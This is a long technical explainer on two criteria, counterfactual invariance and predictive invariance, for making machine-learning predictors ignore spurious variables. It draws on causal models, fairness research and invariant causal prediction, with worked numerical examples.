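# Counterfactual and predictive invariance: two criteria for making a predictor ignore spurious variables

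## Spurious variables and the causal vocabulary needed to discuss them

In machine learning, a spurious variable is one that is associated with the correct answer in the training data but should not influence the prediction. Examples are the landscape behind an animal when the task is to name the animal in a photograph, and a person's gender when the task is to guess their occupation from a short biography. Below, Z usually denotes the spurious variable.

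Researchers define what it means for a predictor to ignore Z in two main ways. Counterfactual invariance requires that the prediction would have been the same had Z been different. Predictive invariance requires that the prediction keep its relation to the right answer when the association between Z and that answer changes. These requirements are different, though they sound alike, and explaining how they differ takes some vocabulary from the study of causation.

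### Why training picks up a spurious variable

Supervised learning starts from a collection of examples, each pairing some features X (the text of a review, the pixels of a photo) with a label Y. A learning algorithm searches for a function f, the predictor, that maps X to a guess at Y. To compare candidates, the analyst chooses a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the guess gets worse, and the algorithm looks for the f with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

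minimise over f: (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This is called empirical risk minimisation, where "risk" means expected loss. The method assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that the test data come from the same distribution (*Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, 2026). If so, every regularity in the training data is worth using, since it will still hold at test time.

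The formula does not distinguish regularities that the analyst approves of from others. With a binary label and the common losses (squared error, cross-entropy), the best predictor is the probability of the label given everything in X. Suppose X carries a trace of Z that helps predict Y beyond what the rest of X provides. Then this probability depends on Z, and any predictor that ignores Z has a higher training loss. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a thought experiment about cows, mostly photographed in green pastures, and camels, mostly photographed in deserts. A network trained on these pictures can reach a low error by separating green landscapes from beige ones, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that were supposed to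 recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens that differed from hospital to hospital.

A model may rely on Z because Z is easier to learn, even where Z adds nothing to the other features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this in a simple case. The real signal is whether two inputs differ (the "exclusive or", XOR), which no linear rule can capture, while the shortcut is linear. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns the shortcut first, and an amount of data that would be enough to learn the XOR alone is not enough to learn it when the shortcut is present.

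A small numerical example quantifies the loss. Let Y be 0 or 1 with equal probability. X consists of a core feature C, which agrees with Y 80% of the time wherever the data come from, and Z itself, which agrees with Y 90% of the time in training. C and Z are independent given Y, so we can multiply their rates. The last column shows what happens if the association reverses and Z agrees with Y only 10% of the time.

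| | Share of cases in training | Share after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| C and Z both match Y | 72% | 8% |
| only C matches Y | 8% | 72% |
| only Z matches Y | 18% | 2% |
| neither matches Y | 2% | 18% |

When C and Z agree, following either gives the same prediction. When they disagree, Z is right in 18 training cases for every 8 in which C is right, so the most accurate predictor in training always follows Z. It is 90% accurate in training but only 10% accurate after the reversal, which is worse than chance. A predictor that uses C alone is 80% accurate in both, but someone choosing by training accuracy would still pick the one that follows Z.

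The predicted probabilities also become inaccurate. In a disagreement, the best training predictor gives Z's value a probability of 18/26, about 69%. After the reversal, disagreements make up 74% of all cases, and Z's value is correct in fewer than 3% of them.

If Z agreed with Y only 70% of the time, less often than C does, the most accurate yes-or-no rule would follow C and ignore Z. But the best predictor that outputs probabilities would still use Z, giving C's value a probability of about 90% when Z agrees with C and 63% when it does not. It would ignore Z only if Z agreed with Y 50% of the time, because Z would then carry no information about Y.

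Arjovsky and colleagues made a similar example from images of handwritten digits. The label matches the digit's class (0–4 or 5–9) 75% of the time. The digit's colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another and 10% in the test set.

In the numerical example, deleting the second component of X solves the problem. Real inputs rarely have a separate component to delete. In a biography, gender affects the names, pronouns and choice of anecdotes, and deleting a field marked "gender" leaves all of these in place. Defining what *would* count as removing gender from the text requires a causal claim about which parts of the text gender produces.

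### Structural causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model as having four parts: background variables, which the model does not explain; the variables of interest; a function for each variable of interest, which computes it from its direct causes and some background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. The background variables are the only source of randomness, so their values determine the values of all the variables of interest.

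Take film reviews. Let Y be the star rating, Z the genre of the film and X the text of the review. A model might be:

- Y = f_Y(U, N_Y)
- Z = f_Z(U, N_Z)
- X = f_X(Y, Z, N_X)

U is some trait of the reviewer that affects both which genre they watch and how generously they rate. The N terms cover all other influences, so N_X includes the reviewer's style and mood. A causal graph shows only which variables directly cause which, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here the graph is Y → X ← Z, plus arrows from U to Y and Z. If nobody has recorded U, a dashed or two-headed line between Y and Z replaces U and its arrows.

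Graphs are useful because they show which variables are associated. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) reviews the rules. In a chain (A → M → B) or a fork (A ← M → B), A and B are associated until one conditions on M, that is, looks only at cases with the same value of M. In a collider (A → M ← B), A and B become associated only when one conditions on M or on something that M causes. For example, two dice are independent, but someone who knows that they add up to seven can work out the value of either die from the other.

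An intervention, written do(Z = z), replaces the equation for Z with the constant z and leaves the other equations alone. Intervening can give very different results from looking at cases where Z happened to equal z. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented drug that doctors give mainly to patients with a certain symptom, which appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. Among those who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the rest. But if everyone were made to take it, 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. The drug does harm on average, but it looks good in the records because the people who receive it were likely to live anyway.

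A counterfactual describes how a particular case that has already happened would have turned out if something about it had been different. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, set out the standard recipe in three steps. The steps for a review of an Adam Sandler comedy are as follows.

1. Abduction: use what was observed to update beliefs about the background variables. The text and rating of this review tell something about this reviewer's style, mood and tastes.
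2. Action: intervene. Replace the equation for genre with Z = romance.
3. Prediction: run the model forward with the updated background variables and see what text comes out.

The result is X(z), the input that would have arisen had Z been z. In the film model, X(z) = f_X(Y, z, N_X), where Y and N_X are the same as in the actual review. So the reviewer and the verdict stay the same, but Hugh Grant replaces Sandler.

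If there is no evidence to take into account, the first step does nothing, and the question is an ordinary one about an intervention. When there is evidence, the first step can change the answer, as an example repeated by Wang and colleagues shows. Somebody offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads is no worse than calling tails, so the effect of the intervention is zero. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won you $10,000.

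Even perfect experiments can fail to settle a counterfactual question. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with two models of a treatment that patients receive at random. In the first, a fair coin flip for each patient decides whether that patient recovers, and the treatment has no effect. In the second, patients whose coin lands heads recover only if treated, and patients whose coin lands tails recover only if untreated. Both models produce the same records and the same trial results, with half the patients recovering in either arm. Under the first model, a patient who received the treatment and died would have died anyway. Under the second, the same patient would have survived without treatment, and no trial can show which model is true. Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that, for a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that its counterfactuals follow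 from its interventions is zero.

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use nearly the same construction with a spurious variable, Z, in place of the treatment. The outcome is Z plus a fair coin flip, modulo 2. Setting Z to 0 or to 1 gives the same fifty-fifty distribution of outcomes, yet changing Z flips the outcome in every case. Similarly, a film-review classifier could label romances and comedies positive equally often and still change its label for each review when the genre changes.

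### Where the association between Z and Y comes from

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) names two mechanisms that tie Z to Y without either causing the other. Confounding means that an unrecorded common cause influences both. Product type can play this role in online reviews. If books attract more cheerful reviewers than clothes do, and book buyers also give out "helpful" votes more freely, then a review's sentiment predicts its votes even if voters pay no attention to sentiment. Selection means that a case enters the data only if it meets some condition that depends on both Z and Y, so whoever assembled the data has conditioned on a collider. Suppose a dataset keeps only films with at least a hundred reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do. Genre then predicts rating within the dataset,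 even if it would not across all films.

Ye and colleagues also count sampling noise as a source of spurious associations, since a small dataset can contain associations that arise by chance. Collecting more data of the same kind would remove these associations, but not those caused by confounding or selection.

Selection alone could produce the numbers in the example. If Z and Y are unrelated in a population, keeping every case where they match and one in nine of those where they do not gives a match rate of 90%. The opposite rule gives 10%, and neither rule changes how Y produces C.

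The direction of causation between X and Y also matters. Veitch and colleagues illustrate this with two text problems. In the first, Y is the number of "helpful" votes on a product review and Z is the review's sentiment. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label, and predicting votes from text is prediction in the causal direction. In the second, Y is the star rating behind a film review and Z is the genre. The reviewer's opinion of the film comes first and shapes the words, so the label causes the text, and prediction is anti-causal, from effect to cause. The kind of data does not determine the direction, since the same product review is a cause of its helpfulness votes and an effect of its author's star rating.

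*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) had already argued that this direction affects which learning tasks are easy and which are hard, in the simplest setting with one cause, one effect and no hidden common causes. It dealt mainly with semi-supervised learning, where some examples lack labels. Veitch and colleagues instead use the distinction to work out what pattern a predictor that ignores Z should show in the data.

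### Splitting the features, and purely spurious association

A full causal graph for a review would need to include topic, tone, writing quality and many other hidden variables, too many to list in practice. Veitch and colleagues instead divide X according to how its parts relate causally to Z and Y, without specifying what the parts are.

- The *Z-free part*, written X_Z^⊥, is whatever Z does not affect. In the helpfulness problem this might be the topic of the review.
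- The *Y-free part*, X_Y^⊥, has no causal link with Y, though Z may affect it. If voters pay no attention to whether a review begins "Great shoes!" or "Bad shoes!", the adjective belongs here.
- The *mixed part*, X_{Y∧Z}, is tied to both. An enthusiastic reviewer may write at greater length and in more detail, and readers find detail helpful.

An ordinary predictor will use the Y-free part, which has no causal link with the label, because it is a proxy for Z, and Z predicts Y through confounding or selection. The mixed part is more complicated. In the helpfulness problem, sentiment affects length and length affects votes, so some of the association between sentiment and votes is causal. In the film problem, the mixed part is a collider. If Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies but in bad films of other genres, then among reviews that mention him, genre and rating are related even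 if they are unrelated overall.

Should a predictor be allowed to use such things? Veitch and colleagues leave that to the analyst and the application, and it is hard to see who else could decide. Letting genre inform a guess about a rating may be perfectly sensible in one product and objectionable in another. They do single out a case that fits the ordinary idea of a spurious association. The association between Y and Z is *purely spurious* if

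Y ⊥ X | X_Z^⊥, Z

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Once one knows Z and the Z-free part of X, in other words, the rest of X says nothing more about Y. The helpfulness problem fails this condition if length matters to voters, since two reviews with the same topic and the same sentiment can still differ in length.

The numerical example satisfies the condition. If we read it as an anti-causal problem, Y causes C, and Z is associated with Y only through selection or confounding. C is then the Z-free part of X, the component that records Z is the Y-free part, and there is no mixed part. C and Z together determine X, so the condition holds automatically.

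All this assumes that the training examples are labeled with Z or a reasonable proxy for it. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) describes such labels as typically available at training time, and Veitch and colleagues suggest using a product review's star rating as a proxy for its sentiment. Z may well be missing after deployment. In the biography problem from *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the deployed model receives only the text, and the link between gender and occupation may have shifted by any amount since training.

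## Counterfactual invariance: the prediction would not have changed

One way to test whether a model relies on something it should ignore is to change that thing and see whether the prediction changes. Engineers call this a stress test. For example, if a sentiment classifier's score changes when we replace "Mexican" with "Indian" in a restaurant review that praises "tasty Mexican food", the classifier has learned something about cuisines that its makers did not want. The test requires no second dataset, and someone who knows nothing about how the model works internally can say beforehand what the right result is.

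Veitch and colleagues turned the practice into a definition. They treat the original and the edited review as a pair of counterfactual inputs, X(z) and X(z'), which differ only because Z differs. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if, for all values z and z',

f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) with probability one

This definition is stricter than any actual test because it covers every value of Z and everything in the input that would change with it, not just the edits somebody thought to make. If a film were a romance instead of a comedy, the review might name Hugh Grant instead of Adam Sandler, but it might also use the word "heartwarming" and spend longer on the plot. A classifier whose prediction depends on "heartwarming" is not invariant to genre, even if it ignores the names.

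In the numerical example with the core feature C, the input is the pair (C, Z), so X(z) is (C, z). Invariance then means f(C, 0) = f(C, 1), so f can depend only on C. The most accurate training predictor violates this, because flipping Z from agreeing with C to disagreeing lowers the probability it gives C's value from 97% to 31%.

The definition doesn't involve the label or the test data, so an analyst can require invariance before knowing where the model will be used. Veitch and colleagues also point out that training such a predictor requires data from only one environment, whereas many other methods for handling changes in the data compare several environments.

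### The part of the input that Z leaves alone

Most inputs have no component labelled C, but Veitch and colleagues prove that there is still a Z-free part of the input, X_Z^⊥, such that f is counterfactually invariant if and only if f(X) is a function of X_Z^⊥ alone.

In the proof, each case has a full set of potential inputs, such as the review as it would have been for a comedy, a romance or a horror film. The actual genre determines which of these is the observed input X, so the set and the genre together determine the prediction. If two versions in the set led to different predictions, f would violate the definition, so an invariant prediction must depend only on the set. It must also be computable from X. X_Z^⊥ is the information that can be worked out both from the whole set without knowing the genre and from X alone. This construction always works if Z is discrete, like genre. For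 a continuous Z, it needs a technical condition on the potential inputs.

The lemma does not guarantee that X_Z^⊥ contains anything useful, but in a small model from Fawkes and Evans it does. Let Z and N be independent fair coin flips, scored 0 or 1, and let X = 2Z + N. Changing Z moves X by two, so X's parity (whether it is odd or even) stays the same. A predictor that uses only X's parity is therefore invariant, even though Z affects X.

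They then prove that such cases are exceptional. When all variables are discrete, in almost every causal model with a given graph, the only invariant functions are those whose inputs do not descend from Z, meaning no chain of arrows leads from Z to any of those inputs. "Almost every" means the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible models. If every recorded variable descends from Z, only constant predictors are left.

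If we treat the whole review as one variable that genre affects, the theorem is bad news for a text classifier. But the exceptions are fragile only if we insist on exact invariance. If we add to the model above a mechanism by which Z changes whether X is odd in one case out of a thousand, the odd-or-even predictor is no longer invariant, though it still gives the same answer 99.9% of the time. A real text model will probably satisfy the definition approximately or not at all.

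### Same prediction, or same distribution of predictions

Weaker definitions compare distributions of predictions instead of the predictions themselves. Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, choose a set W of observed variables and look at all cases that share the values W = w. Among these cases, the predictions that would have arisen under Z = z must have the same distribution as those that would have arisen under Z = z':

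P(f(X(z)) = y | W = w) = P(f(X(z')) = y | W = w)

Fawkes and Evans use nearly the same definition but also always condition on the value Z actually had. If W is empty, Quinzan and colleagues' version reduces to equality of interventional distributions, which means that forcing Z to z across the whole population produces the same mix of predictions as forcing it to z'.

Almost-sure invariance, the original definition, implies all of these. Among the distributional versions, conditioning on more variables gives a stronger requirement, because an equality that holds in every small group also holds after pooling the groups. The weakest version is equality of interventional distributions, which conditions on nothing.

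The coin-flip model from Fawkes and Evans, in which changing Z flips every outcome, shows that the gap between the top and the bottom of this ordering is as wide as it could be. To turn the model's outcome into a prediction, let Z and U be independent fair coins, let the input X be the single bit Z XOR U, and let f return X unchanged.

| | Prediction if Z = 0 | Prediction if Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
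| U = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| U = 1 | 1 | 0 |

The flip appears when we compare entries within each row, but not when we compare the columns. Whether a distributional definition detects the flip depends on what it conditions on.

| Requirement | In this model |
|---|---|
| Equal distributions when one sets Z for everybody | holds |
| Equal distributions given the actual Z | holds |
| Equal distributions given the actual prediction | holds |
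| Equal distributions given both | fails |
| Equal predictions with probability one | fails in every case |

If we know only that the prediction was 1, U is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the counterfactual distributions still match. If we also know that Z was 0, U must have been 1, and the prediction under Z = 1 would have been 0. So with W = X, this predictor satisfies the definition from Quinzan and colleagues but not the one from Fawkes and Evans.

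Fawkes and Evans conclude that the last two requirements in the table, almost-sure invariance and distributional invariance given X and the actual Z, are equivalent for a predictor f that is a fixed function of X. If we know X, we know f(X), so the distribution under the actual value of Z gives one prediction probability 1. The counterfactual distribution can match only if it also gives that prediction probability 1.

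The coin model is an extreme case of a problem that can also be milder. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, considers a test score X that is normally distributed in each of two groups, with a different mean and spread in each. The predictor uses score and group to calculate how many standard deviations a person is above their own group's mean. Its output has the same distribution in both groups, and would still have if people were assigned to groups at random. The prediction a person would have received in the other group depends on the correlation ρ between their two potential scores. If their actual prediction is p, the other prediction would follow a normal distribution with mean ρp and variance 1 − ρ². It is certain to equal p only if ρ = 1. With ρ = 0.5, a person one standard deviation above average has about a 28% chance of having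 been below average in the other group. Nobody can measure ρ, because each person's score is observed in only one group.

### Counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed essentially the same condition as a definition of fairness, four years before Veitch and colleagues. In that paper, Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for a person with given features and a given Z, the distribution of predictions would be the same had Z been different. This definition conditions on everything observed about the person, including Z, so it is the strong distributional version. It is therefore equivalent to counterfactual invariance for any predictor that is a fixed function of its inputs.

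Requiring identical predictions is stricter than requiring identical distributions of predictions only if the predictor adds randomness of its own. If it tosses a fresh coin in each hypothetical world, for example, the distributions match but the two predictions may differ. Kusner and colleagues considered the stricter wording but preferred theirs, partly because they doubted that such a coin toss is unfair.

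The best argument for caring about individual cases comes from fairness. A weaker criterion, equality of interventional distributions, involves no counterfactuals and is in principle testable by experiment, but Kusner and colleagues object that it constrains only an average. A system could strongly favour half the people because of their race and strongly penalise the other half without changing the average. The reply that such cancelling does not happen in practice is itself a counterfactual claim.

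The individual question is also close to the one courts ask. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) cites *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Georgia's use of the death penalty. The Court required evidence that race had played a part in the decision in McCleskey's case, not just a disparity between racial groups.

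Invariance to Z can require a predictor to use Z. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive driving, U, causes accidents and also a taste for red cars. People of a certain race like red cars too but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a linear version, with X the preference for red,

X = αZ + βU and Y = γU

A predictor based on X alone charges people more for their race. Regressing Y on both X and Z gives

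(γ/β)X − (αγ/β)Z = γU

The second term subtracts exactly what race contributed to the taste for red cars. If we count Z as an input, the Z-free part is (X − αZ)/β, a combination of the recorded variables X and Z. We could not make this correction if we had deleted the race column.

The correction depends on U being the same number whatever the person's race. Silva notes that an equation like X = Z + U implies this without stating it, because all of a person's potential outcomes share a single error term. If each value of Z had its own error term, every experiment could still give the same results, but the corrected predictor would no longer be fair.

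Kusner and colleagues tried the idea on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from entrance test scores, college grades, race and sex. They believed that race and sex affect both kinds of score, which left no recorded feature that a fair predictor could use directly. One of their models instead inferred a hidden variable, "knowledge", that influences all the scores. Another subtracted the average contribution of race and sex from each score and used the remainder. Their root-mean-square errors were 0.929 and 0.918, modestly higher than the 0.873 of a model that used everything and the 0.894 of one that left out only race and sex. But they checked fairness by assuming that one of their own causal models was true, so the experiment gives no evidence that the model is right.

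### What the criterion buys when the association shifts

Passing stress tests would be of limited interest if it had nothing to do with accuracy. Veitch and colleagues prove that it does, for a particular family of changes between training and use. They call two distributions P and Q *causally compatible* if

- both obey the same causal graph,
- the label has the same distribution in both, P(Y) = Q(Y), and
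- they differ only in how common each value of the unrecorded confounder is, or in the rule that selects cases into the data.

So the way opinions produce reviews stays fixed, but the share of book reviews may change, or a site may drop its rule that a film needs a hundred reviews to appear.

Among counterfactually invariant predictors, the one with the lowest expected squared error or cross-entropy in training also has the lowest in every causally compatible target, under conditions that depend on the causal structure. Finding it requires no data from the target.

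By the lemma, an invariant predictor is a function of X_Z^⊥. For either loss, the best such function is the average label given that part of the input, E[Y | X_Z^⊥]. So the theorem holds if this average is the same in the training and target distributions.

With anti-causal data, where the label causes the features, P(Y | X_Z^⊥) does not change. Given the rating the reviewer had in mind, the Z-free part of the text depends on neither the confounder nor the selection rule, so P(X_Z^⊥ | Y) stays the same. P(Y) also stays the same, by assumption, and Bayes' rule determines P(Y | X_Z^⊥) from these two distributions. The numerical example is anti-causal, and its predictor based on C was right 80% of the time both before and after the reversal.

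The same argument works in the causal direction if selection alone produces the non-causal association between Z and Y and that association is purely spurious. Suppose it is not purely spurious, because sentiment affects the length of a product review, which affects its helpfulness. Helpfulness is then a common effect of topic and length. Among equally helpful reviews, those on dull topics tend to be longer, so topic becomes associated with sentiment. A new selection rule that depends on sentiment would therefore change the mix of topics at each level of helpfulness, and P(X_Z^⊥ | Y) would not be stable.

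Confounding in the causal direction is harder. Here the theorem requires a purely spurious association and also an additive effect:

Y = g(X_Z^⊥) + h(U) + noise

where U is the confounder and the noise averages zero whatever the value of X_Z^⊥. Since U is independent of X_Z^⊥, the best invariant predictor is g(X_Z^⊥) plus the average of h(U). A different mix of confounders could only shift this by a constant, and because the average label is the same in both distributions, the constant is the same too.

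Without additivity, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose that half of all product reviews discuss how the item is made and half discuss its style. Clothes shoppers find only the first kind helpful, and book buyers only the second. Product type also affects sentiment, so it is the confounder. Assume that the text gives no other clue to product type. If 90% of training reviews are about clothes, the best invariant predictor labels a review helpful only if it discusses how the item is made, and it is right 90% of the time. If only 10% of reviews are about clothes after deployment, it is right 10% of the time. Half of all reviews are helpful in both settings, so the distributions are causally compatible. The predictor fails even though it ignores sentiment perfectly, because most reviews are now about books, and book buyers find the other kind of review helpful.

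If one kind of shopper were simply more generous with votes on every topic, the effect would be additive and this could not happen.

For anti-causal data one can say more than that the ranking of invariant predictors survives. An invariant predictor's outputs then have the same distribution for every value of Z among cases with the same label. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for data whose mix of sources changes, uses this to write the share of cases that receive a prediction ŷ as

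P(f(X) = ŷ) = Σ_y P(f(X) = ŷ | Y = y) P(Y = y)

Z no longer affects the prediction. The predictor's error rates for each label stay the same, and if the labels keep their proportions, so does its expected loss.

Anthis and Veitch add a case in which the best invariant predictor outperforms every other predictor, including those that use Z. In this case, the association is purely spurious and comes from selection, and the target distribution has no selection. If selection depended on the label, P(Y) must again be the same in the training and target distributions. If it depended on the features that cause the label, as when a lender has records only of people who chose to apply, P(Y) can differ. On this view, the apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy comes partly from measuring accuracy on biased data. When the labels are wrong, for example because police record some groups' crimes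 more often, Anthis and Veitch find no straightforward condition that gives the same result. If Z remains informative in the target distribution, an invariant predictor can be less accurate than one that uses Z, even in the worst case over compatible distributions.

### What one has to assume

The condition P(Y) = Q(Y) is easy to overlook. Suppose that in the numerical example the share of cases with Y = 1 rises from 50% to 90% and nothing else changes. The probability that Y is 1 then rises from 80% to 97% when C is 1, and from 20% to 69% when C is 0. The best rule based on C is now to predict 1 in every case, which is 90% accurate, while the invariant predictor from training stays at 80%. An analyst who knows the new share can correct the predictor with Bayes' rule, because in anti-causal data the distribution of C given Y has not changed.

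Knowing the causal graph is a larger demand. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) penalises an image model whenever intervening on an effect changes the predicted value of its cause. But intervening on the cause *should* change the predicted effect, so someone who draws the arrow the wrong way round penalises the model for behaving correctly. Quinzan and colleagues call the assumption of a known graph a key limitation of all work in the area. They also say they found it hard to give convincing real examples in which their own assumptions hold, because one can nearly always think of a confounder that would add a missing link.

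The graphs that Veitch and colleagues use also leave out any common cause of Z and the Z-free part of the input. If book reviews are more upbeat than clothing reviews and cover different topics, product type makes sentiment and topic correlated, though neither affects the other. With such a common cause, the proofs above no longer hold as written, and the training methods that Veitch and colleagues derive from these graphs discard more information than necessary.

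Finally, "had Z been different" needs a definite meaning. It more or less has one when Z is the cuisine in a restaurant review, but the meaning is less clear when Z is a person's race. Anthis and Veitch describe Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant whom a court rates as likely to reoffend based on where he has lived, his jobs and his past arrests. A White Bob could be someone born to White parents, or someone whose parents were themselves born to White parents, and he may or may not have grown up in the same mostly Black neighbourhood. Each version gives a different X(z), and a predictor can be invariant under one but not another. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that somebody has to choose which alternative worlds count and how to judge their closeness to ours.

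Kusner and colleagues answer that an intervention on race is shorthand for many more specific interventions, some of which people can carry out. For example, researchers have put randomly chosen names on job applications to change the race that employers perceive. Narrowing the intervention in this way makes the counterfactual clear, but a predictor whose output doesn't change with the name may still depend on the applicant's neighbourhood.

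The statistician Philip Dawid, whose criticism Silva discusses, goes further and calls counterfactual assumptions metaphysical, because no possible experiment could refute some of their consequences. Silva also dislikes using counterfactuals where they are unnecessary but thinks that some questions require them. Whether Bob would have received the same rating is plausibly one of those questions. Accuracy under a shift does not require counterfactuals, because expected loss depends only on the joint distribution of predictions and labels. Two predictors with the same joint distribution have the same expected loss, even if changing Z would flip every prediction of one and none of the other.

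## Predictive invariance: the prediction keeps its relation to the label

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model wants to know how often the model will be wrong and what its scores mean. The answers depend only on predictions and labels, which the hospital can record. The hospital does not need to know what a patient's X-ray would have looked like on a different machine.

The best argument for predictive invariance is that an analyst can check it directly, for example by using records from two hospitals to see whether predictions relate to labels in the same way in both. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) point out that answers to counterfactual questions depend on the correlation between a case's potential outcomes, which cannot be measured, and that their method for finding causes does not.

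Lopez-Paz (2026) argues more broadly in *Against All Likelihood* that a regularity found across many sources deserves more trust than one that is merely frequent in the largest source. If a language model's training text repeats "The capital of France is Berlin" often enough, the model will assign the sentence a high probability. A person would believe it only if newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers all agreed. I would add that the sources must not all share the same mistake, which matters a great deal in practice.

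Terminology varies between papers. Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, define predictive invariance across environments, without a recorded Z. Makar and colleagues start from a recorded Z and use the term "risk invariance".

### Sufficiency: a score means the same thing everywhere

Let E label the environment, such as the hospital, and let φ(X) be the features that a model extracts from its input. These features satisfy *sufficiency* if

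Y ⊥ E | φ(X)

Predictive invariance means that among cases with the same extracted features φ(X), the label has the same distribution in every environment. If φ(X) is a risk score and 70% of patients with a certain score have pneumonia in one hospital, then 70% of patients with that score have it in the other hospitals too. A doctor who changes hospitals can therefore interpret the scores the same way.

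In the earlier numerical example, the core feature C agrees with Y 80% of the time. Suppose we have two training environments, and Z agrees with Y 90% of the time in the first and 80% in the second.

| What the model uses | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| C alone: chance that C's value is right | 80% | 80% |
| Z alone: chance that Z's value is right | 90% | 80% |
| C and Z, when they disagree: chance that Z's value is right | 69% | 50% |
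| nothing: chance that Y = 1 | 50% | 50% |

C satisfies sufficiency, and any set of features that includes Z violates it. Mixing the two datasets half and half hides this difference. Z's value is right in 59% of disagreements in the mixture, so ordinary training produces a predictor that follows Z. *Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models* (2025) makes the same point about regression: pooling data from several environments does not remove the bias that spurious features cause.

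The model in the last row of the table also satisfies sufficiency, but it is useless because it uses nothing. A method must therefore require low error as well as sufficiency. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) constructs problems in which many directions in the input are invariant but do not help to predict the label, so it scores each direction on both its invariance and how much it helps to predict the label.

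We need environments that differ in the *association* between Z and Y. Using the recorded Z itself as the environment can be badly misleading. Suppose we split the first training set into cases with Z = 1 and cases with Z = 0. When C is 1, the chance that Y is 1 is 97% in one half and 31% in the other. C now appears to violate sufficiency, because the split has made Y = 1 common in one half and rare in the other.

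### From causes to invariance and back

The usual explanation for why some features have a stable relation to the label is that they cause the label. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces this idea to the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, who realised in 1943 that causal variables lead to invariance. If an environment changes neither the function that computes Y from its direct causes nor the noise in Y, the distribution of Y given those causes stays the same, even if the causes themselves become more or less common.

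Indirect causes don't have this property. If A affects B and B affects Y, intervening on B can break the association between A and Y without changing the mechanism that produces Y.

Peters and colleagues reversed Haavelmo's implication by searching for invariance to find the causes, rather than deducing invariance from known causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, starts from a list of candidate variables and data from several environments. One version for linear models works as follows.

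1. Choose a subset S of the candidates and fit one regression of Y on S to the data from all environments together.
2. Compute the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and the fitted values of Y. Test whether their mean and variance are the same in each environment as in the rest of the data. If the differences are too large to attribute to chance at significance level α, reject S.
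3. Repeat this for every subset, including the empty one.
4. Report only the variables that belong to every subset that survived.

If the test is valid, Step 4 guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every variable the method reports is a direct cause of Y. The test rejects the true set of direct causes with probability at most α, and whenever that set is not rejected, the intersection cannot contain anything outside it. The method needs no correction for testing many subsets, because a mistake about any other subset cannot add a false cause when the true set is not rejected.

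As an example of what the method can learn from different environments, suppose A is the only direct cause of Y, B is an effect of Y, and we have two large datasets.

| What differs between the environments | Surviving subsets | Reported causes |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | all four | none |
| how Y produces B | the empty set, {A} | none |
| the distribution of A | {A}, {A, B} | A |
| both | {A} | A |

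In the second row, Y has the same distribution in both environments, so the empty set passes the test and the intersection is empty. The method therefore selects no variables when the data cannot determine which to choose. It also selects none when there is only one environment, for the same reason.

Peters and colleagues give an example from experiments where biologists disabled individual genes in yeast. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the intervention data than in the ordinary data, so the empty set fails. Once they accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. The method therefore reports the second gene, unless some subset without that gene also passes, in which case it reports nothing.

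According to Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, when the environments are informative enough, the invariant subsets are exactly those that contain all direct causes of Y and none of its effects, direct or indirect. Two conditions are necessary for this. Changes between environments must make every subset that leaves out a direct cause non-invariant, and they must do the same for every subset that includes an effect. The second row of the table violates the condition on direct causes, and the third row violates the condition on effects.

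The survival of {A, B} in the third row is a problem for Zhang and colleagues because they want to find the mechanism behind Y. They count B as a false discovery, like a biological readout downstream of the outcome. For prediction, B is a good feature as long as the way Y produces it doesn't change, and the core feature C in the numerical example is also an effect of Y. More generally, whether sufficiency is the right requirement depends on the causal graph.

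### Testing and searching in practice

The theory assumes that we know the distributions, but with finite data the tests can fail. Patel tried two natural designs that should have rejected a truly invariant set 5% of the time; one rejected it 49% of the time and the other always did. A third design was better but still rejected too often. These false rejections break the guarantee, which requires that the test not reject the true set.

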